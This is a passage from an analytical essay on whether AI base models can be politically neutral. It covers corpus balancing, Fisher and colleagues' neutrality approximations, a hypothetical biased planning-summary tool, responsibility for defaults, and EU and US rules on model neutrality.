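Feenberg accuses the substantive theorists of fatalism, and his criticism also applies to substantive accounts of base models. He writes that in Heidegger's thought technology "rigidifies into destiny", but he himself calls technology "not a destiny but a scene of struggle".

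Research on diversity supports him. Springer and colleagues put short notes about topic, events and characters before each document in pretraining. In post-training, they taught the model to write good responses to such notes but did not train it on the notes themselves. The finished model first writes a note, drawing on the full range of its pretraining, and then answers like an assistant. A 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between an ordinary tuned model and a base model. Since a different training method removed most of the sameness, the result suggests that sameness is not essential to the technology.

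Concentration is a harder case for Feenberg, because people can't struggle over a design they have no part in. Adding notes to a corpus means pretraining again, which costs millions of dollars even at Olmo 3's scale, and people who download the weights come too late to influence the corpus. Feenberg answers that whoever controls a technical system shapes how it develops, so control from below could make it develop differently. A publicly run project that answered to its users could test this. If it ended up with much the same corpus and the same defaults as the companies, that would be good evidence for Ellul.

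## Can a base model be made neutral, and who answers for it if not?

A publicly run project would still have to choose a corpus, and every corpus gives some texts more weight than others. Suppose its developers seek political balance by including 100 left-leaning documents and 100 right-leaning ones. Of the left-leaning documents, 80 are about climate and 20 are about taxes, while 20 of the right-leaning documents are about climate and 80 are about taxes. The corpus is balanced overall, but left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones four to one on climate and are outnumbered four to one on taxes.

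The developers could balance each topic separately, but they would first have to decide what counts as a topic and whether to count documents or words. If right-leaning documents on taxes are twice as long as left-leaning ones, an equal number of each gives the right twice as much training text. A developer can make a corpus neutral in some chosen respect, but not in every respect at once.

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that AI cannot avoid favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, that a moderate answer is also a political position, and that silence helps whichever side is already stronger. They add that nobody can fully verify neutrality, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. Training data also carry people's biases,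 and a model that is neutral on average can still give a one-sided answer.

Neutrality may exist even if nobody can verify it, which weakens the argument from verification. The argument about averages is strong for base models, because a model that supports each side of a dispute in half of its editorials still produces one-sided editorials. Fisher and colleagues concede that narrower kinds of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind them.

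They also adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality can be a matter of degree. The impossibility argument therefore refutes a developer's claim that a base model is simply neutral, but not the claim that the model treats two parties more evenly than a rival model does on a published list of topics.

### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. The first four in the table apply to a single answer, the next three to a whole system, and the eighth to all the systems people can use. The proposals are about AI systems in general, so the table's last column applies them to base models.

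| Technique | Condition | What happens with a base model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The output is empty | The model always predicts a next token, so other software has to block the output |
| Avoidance | The output is far enough from a direct answer | The model often does this by accident |
| Reasonable pluralism | The output contains all reasonable viewpoints | One continuation often contains one viewpoint |
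| Output transparency | A description of its bias accompanies the output | A separate classifier has to supply the description |
| Uniform neutrality | Facts about the user or topic make little difference to the output | This conflicts with accurate prediction |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model that shares the user's bias | The model tends to match the prompt, which may not match the user |
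| System transparency | A description of its bias accompanies the model | This works as well as it does for an assistant |
| Neutrality through diversity | Outputs vary enough across models | This depends on developers making different models |

A base model can write a refusal if the prompt looks like a conversation with a cautious chatbot, but a slightly different prompt may produce the requested essay instead. The model also treats an instruction to avoid politics as text to continue. Fine-tuning could make refusals reliable, but the result would no longer be a base model.

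Fisher and colleagues illustrate avoidance with a user who asks what share of the budget should go to schools. The model replies that schools serve students between the ages of 5 and 18. A base model that follows the question with another exam question is at least as far from a direct answer, so the formal condition can't distinguish tactful avoidance from a failure to answer.

Repeated sampling gives a base model a kind of pluralism, but a user needs 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a viewpoint that appears in 10% of continuations. A prompt that resembles a debating handbook would probably work better, but someone would still have to decide which viewpoints are reasonable.

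Uniform neutrality is the hardest kind of neutrality to reconcile with pretraining. Fisher and colleagues want the question "Where can I register to vote?" to get an informative answer in liberal and conservative states alike. But if the question appears on a forum where people usually reply with jokes about the other party, an accurate model will predict a joke. If the model didn't use the forum as context, its predictions would be worse.

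The diversity condition requires the variance across models to exceed some threshold. Suppose nine models lean 2 points left and one leans 18 points right. Their average lean is zero and the variance is 36. Five models leaning 6 points left and five leaning 6 points right have the same average and variance, but they offer people a much more even choice.

Fisher and colleagues also tested how assistants answer political questions. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints on 99.3% of opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side on about 21%. GPT-4o labelled the answers, including its own, and agreed with human checkers only 75% of the time. Even so, the results suggest that developers can make an assistant highly pluralistic. For a base model, the more practical options are to change the corpus, describe the leanings that remain, or offer a different model.

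### Who answers for a default?

If base models are neutral tools, their developers have little to answer for. According to a commentary on David Morrow's work published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the neutrality thesis seems to absolve engineers and leaves users responsible for the consequences. With base models, a developer can pass responsibility to the company that fine-tunes the model, and that company can pass it to its customers.

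Morrow's own argument shows why this is wrong. Technology makes some actions easier, and even decent people respond to that. Industrial fishing gear makes it easy to catch too many fish, so the stock can collapse even though nobody wanted it to. Similarly, keeping a base model's default takes a company no effort, while finding and changing it takes work. If hundreds of companies keep the same default, hundreds of products will share a leaning that none of the companies chose.

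The commentary objects that a fisherman who knows he is contributing to the collapse deserves some blame. That seems right, and it suggests assigning responsibility according to what each party could have found out and changed. The shares don't have to add up to a fixed total. If a manufacturer sells a boiler with a faulty valve and the fitter skips the safety test, the fitter's failure doesn't excuse the manufacturer.

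### A tilt in planning summaries

In a hypothetical case, a firm fine-tunes an open-weight base model to summarise residents' comments on planning proposals, and sells the tool to town councils. The 5,000 fine-tuning examples are about parking, libraries and refuse collection. A council uses the tool to summarise comments on a proposed wind farm, and opponents complain that the summary favours supporters.

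The firm writes 200 test consultations with evenly divided comments and finds that 65% of the summaries open with an argument for the wind farm. With 200 tests, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain a 15-point gap from an even split. The firm then runs two comparisons to find the cause.

| Model | Summaries that open in favour |
|---|---|
| The firm's product | 65% |
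| The same base model, with sample summaries in the prompt instead of fine-tuning | 63% |
| A different base model with the same fine-tuning | 53% |

These results suggest that the leaning came from pretraining and persisted because the fine-tuning examples had nothing to do with energy. If the second base model had also scored 65%, the cause could have been either the fine-tuning data or a leaning that both base models had learned from similar corpora.

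The developer could have measured the base model's stance on environmental policy and published the result, but it could hardly have tested the model for a product that did not yet exist. The firm knew what the product was for and could easily have run 200 test summaries. The firm can probably fix the problem with balanced examples about energy. The council owes its residents a fair hearing and could have checked a few summaries, although it presumably bought the tool to avoid reading every comment.

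The firm therefore bears most of the responsibility for this product. The developer would bear more if it had advertised the model as politically neutral, or had found the leaning and not disclosed it. If the developer had published a clear warning, the firm would have almost no excuse.

An instrumentalist could say that the base model was a neutral tool and the firm simply failed to test its product. The firm did fail to test its product, but it didn't create the leaning, which every other firm that builds on the same model will also have to find and correct.

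### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act applies to many base models before anyone fine-tunes them. It regulates "general-purpose" AI models, which under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally include any model that can generate language and took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (individual calculations) to train. The provider, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, must document it, give information about it to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, but these duties don't include making the model politically neutral.

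The planning firm would become a provider itself only if its changes significantly altered the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. As a rough test, the guidelines ask whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the same model, compute is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens. If the firm's examples average 1,000 tokens and it trains on them three times, it uses

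5,000 × 1,000 × 3 = 15 million tokens.

A third of a 6-trillion-token pretraining run is 2 trillion tokens, or about 130,000 times as much. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Even then, they must document only their own changes and data.

Compute is a poor measure of how much a model's values have changed. In the trading-clerk experiment, 164 examples were enough to reverse which principle a model usually followed. A firm could do something similar to a real model while staying far below the compute threshold. The firm might still have duties as the provider of a finished AI system, which the Act treats separately. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

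The public summary could help the firm choose a base model. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), it covers every stage of training. Large providers must list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. They must also name any general-purpose models on the market that generated synthetic training data, which could reveal that a base model was trained on output from another company's assistant.

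The Commission hopes that firms will use the summary to judge how diverse the data are and to guard against discrimination. But providers only have to disclose the total amount of each type of data, such as text or images, within three very broad ranges, and can leave out the exact mix of sources. The planning firm might learn that the corpus included environmental campaigners' websites, but not how much weight the developer gave them. It might get no other documentation, because the Act doesn't require providers of free, open-source models to inform such firms unless the model poses systemic risk.

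Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five public summaries by January 12, 2026, and none from a major provider. The duty to publish them had applied since August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 for models already on the market when it took effect. Enforcement started on August 2, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Firms that build on general-purpose models can now report a provider to the EU's AI Office. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It adds that the EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk AI systems did not change the date enforcement began.

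### "Ideological neutrality" in US purchasing

The US government requires neutrality only in the models it buys. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires these models to be truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output unless the user has asked for them or can readily see them.

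The word "intentionally" makes the order similar to Kroes and van de Poel's account of embodied values, which excludes unplanned side effects. If a base model picked up a leaning by accident, its developer would not have encoded it intentionally, but it is less clear whether the model would still count as a neutral tool.

In December 2025, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum telling agencies how to apply the order. It gave them until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documentation and a way for users to report biased output. They can also ask about pretraining and bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

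Agencies don't have to apply these requirements to free, open-source models, although they should check such models before use. Many base models are free to download, so an agency could adopt one without any contractual promise of neutrality.

The contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) goes further by prohibiting a contractor's AI system from systematically favouring any party, ideology or viewpoint "in its default behavior", whether or not anyone intended it. The contractor must test for bias and correct it at no extra cost. If it has fine-tuned another company's model, it must explain the changes on request. The planning firm would therefore have to fix a leaning it had inherited.

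Default behaviour is hard to define for a base model. The clause makes an exception when the user explicitly requests a particular perspective. The first half of an editorial isn't an explicit request, so a base model could violate the clause by continuing the editorial accurately.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has proposed its own clause. It published the current draft in June 2026 to replace one from March (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The March version met substantial resistance from industry (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). According to Venable (2026), the new draft would forbid contractors to embed ideological judgments intentionally, including through the selection of training data. It no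 longer gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. GSA does not appear to have adopted the new clause.

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that Vought's memorandum lets vendors evaluate their own models and doesn't require them to say where their training data came from. Agencies also have to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most leading developers already had contracts. These gaps are serious if bias comes from the data, as Hickok argues. A vendor could pass its own tests on well-known political topics without revealing anything about its training data.

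### Disclosure, choice and deliberate values

Even good disclosure would not remove a model's leaning. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would show where a system stands on, for example, economic and social questions, and describe its training data and developers. Each country and language would have its own label. The strongest objection is that, in research they cite, biased models influenced people's political decisions even when people knew about the bias. Disclosure is more useful to a firm that can test and retrain a model than to someone reading its output.

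Fisher and colleagues warn that a government that wrote the label could require questions that favour the ruling party, such as how strongly a model supports the current leader. Independent organisations would be safer in that respect, but they have less money and usually can't force companies to cooperate.

A list of training sources is not enough either, because it is hard to predict a model's behaviour from its corpus. When Ceron and colleagues tested Pythia, it slightly favoured restricting migration, even though its corpus leans left. A useful label would describe the training data and report the results of tests on the model.

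Another response is to let people choose among models with different leanings. At present the choice may be narrow. Ceron and colleagues found similar political stances in separate pretraining corpora, which led them to suggest that differences in curation may have little effect on a corpus's overall politics. Fisher and colleagues also note that people tend to prefer models that reinforce their own views. More choice could therefore reduce their exposure to opposing arguments.

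A more basic objection is that the person who chooses the model is often not the person it affects. The residents who commented on the wind farm did not choose the summarising tool, so having more models to choose from would not have helped them. Choice works best when people use a model for their own purposes and can easily switch to another.

The third response is to decide openly which values a base model should have and build them into its training, as in the experiments with documents about well-behaved AIs. The strongest objection is that a developer has no authority to choose values for everyone who will use products built on its model. Publishing the values and inviting the public to help choose them would partly answer this, though people in other countries might still use the model without having had any say. But leaving the corpus alone doesn't give them a say either, and it makes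 the developer's influence harder to see and dispute.

Rules based on intention can discourage developers from making such choices openly. Suppose a developer finds that its corpus has 1.77 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones, as Dolma 3 did in Ceron and colleagues' sample. It could equalise the numbers by including each right-leaning document an average of 1.77 times, but it would then be deliberately selecting training data by ideology, which is close to what GSA's draft forbids. The developer could reply that it was aiming for balance, but a competitor that noticed the same imbalance and did nothing would have less to explain, even if its model had a stronger political lean.
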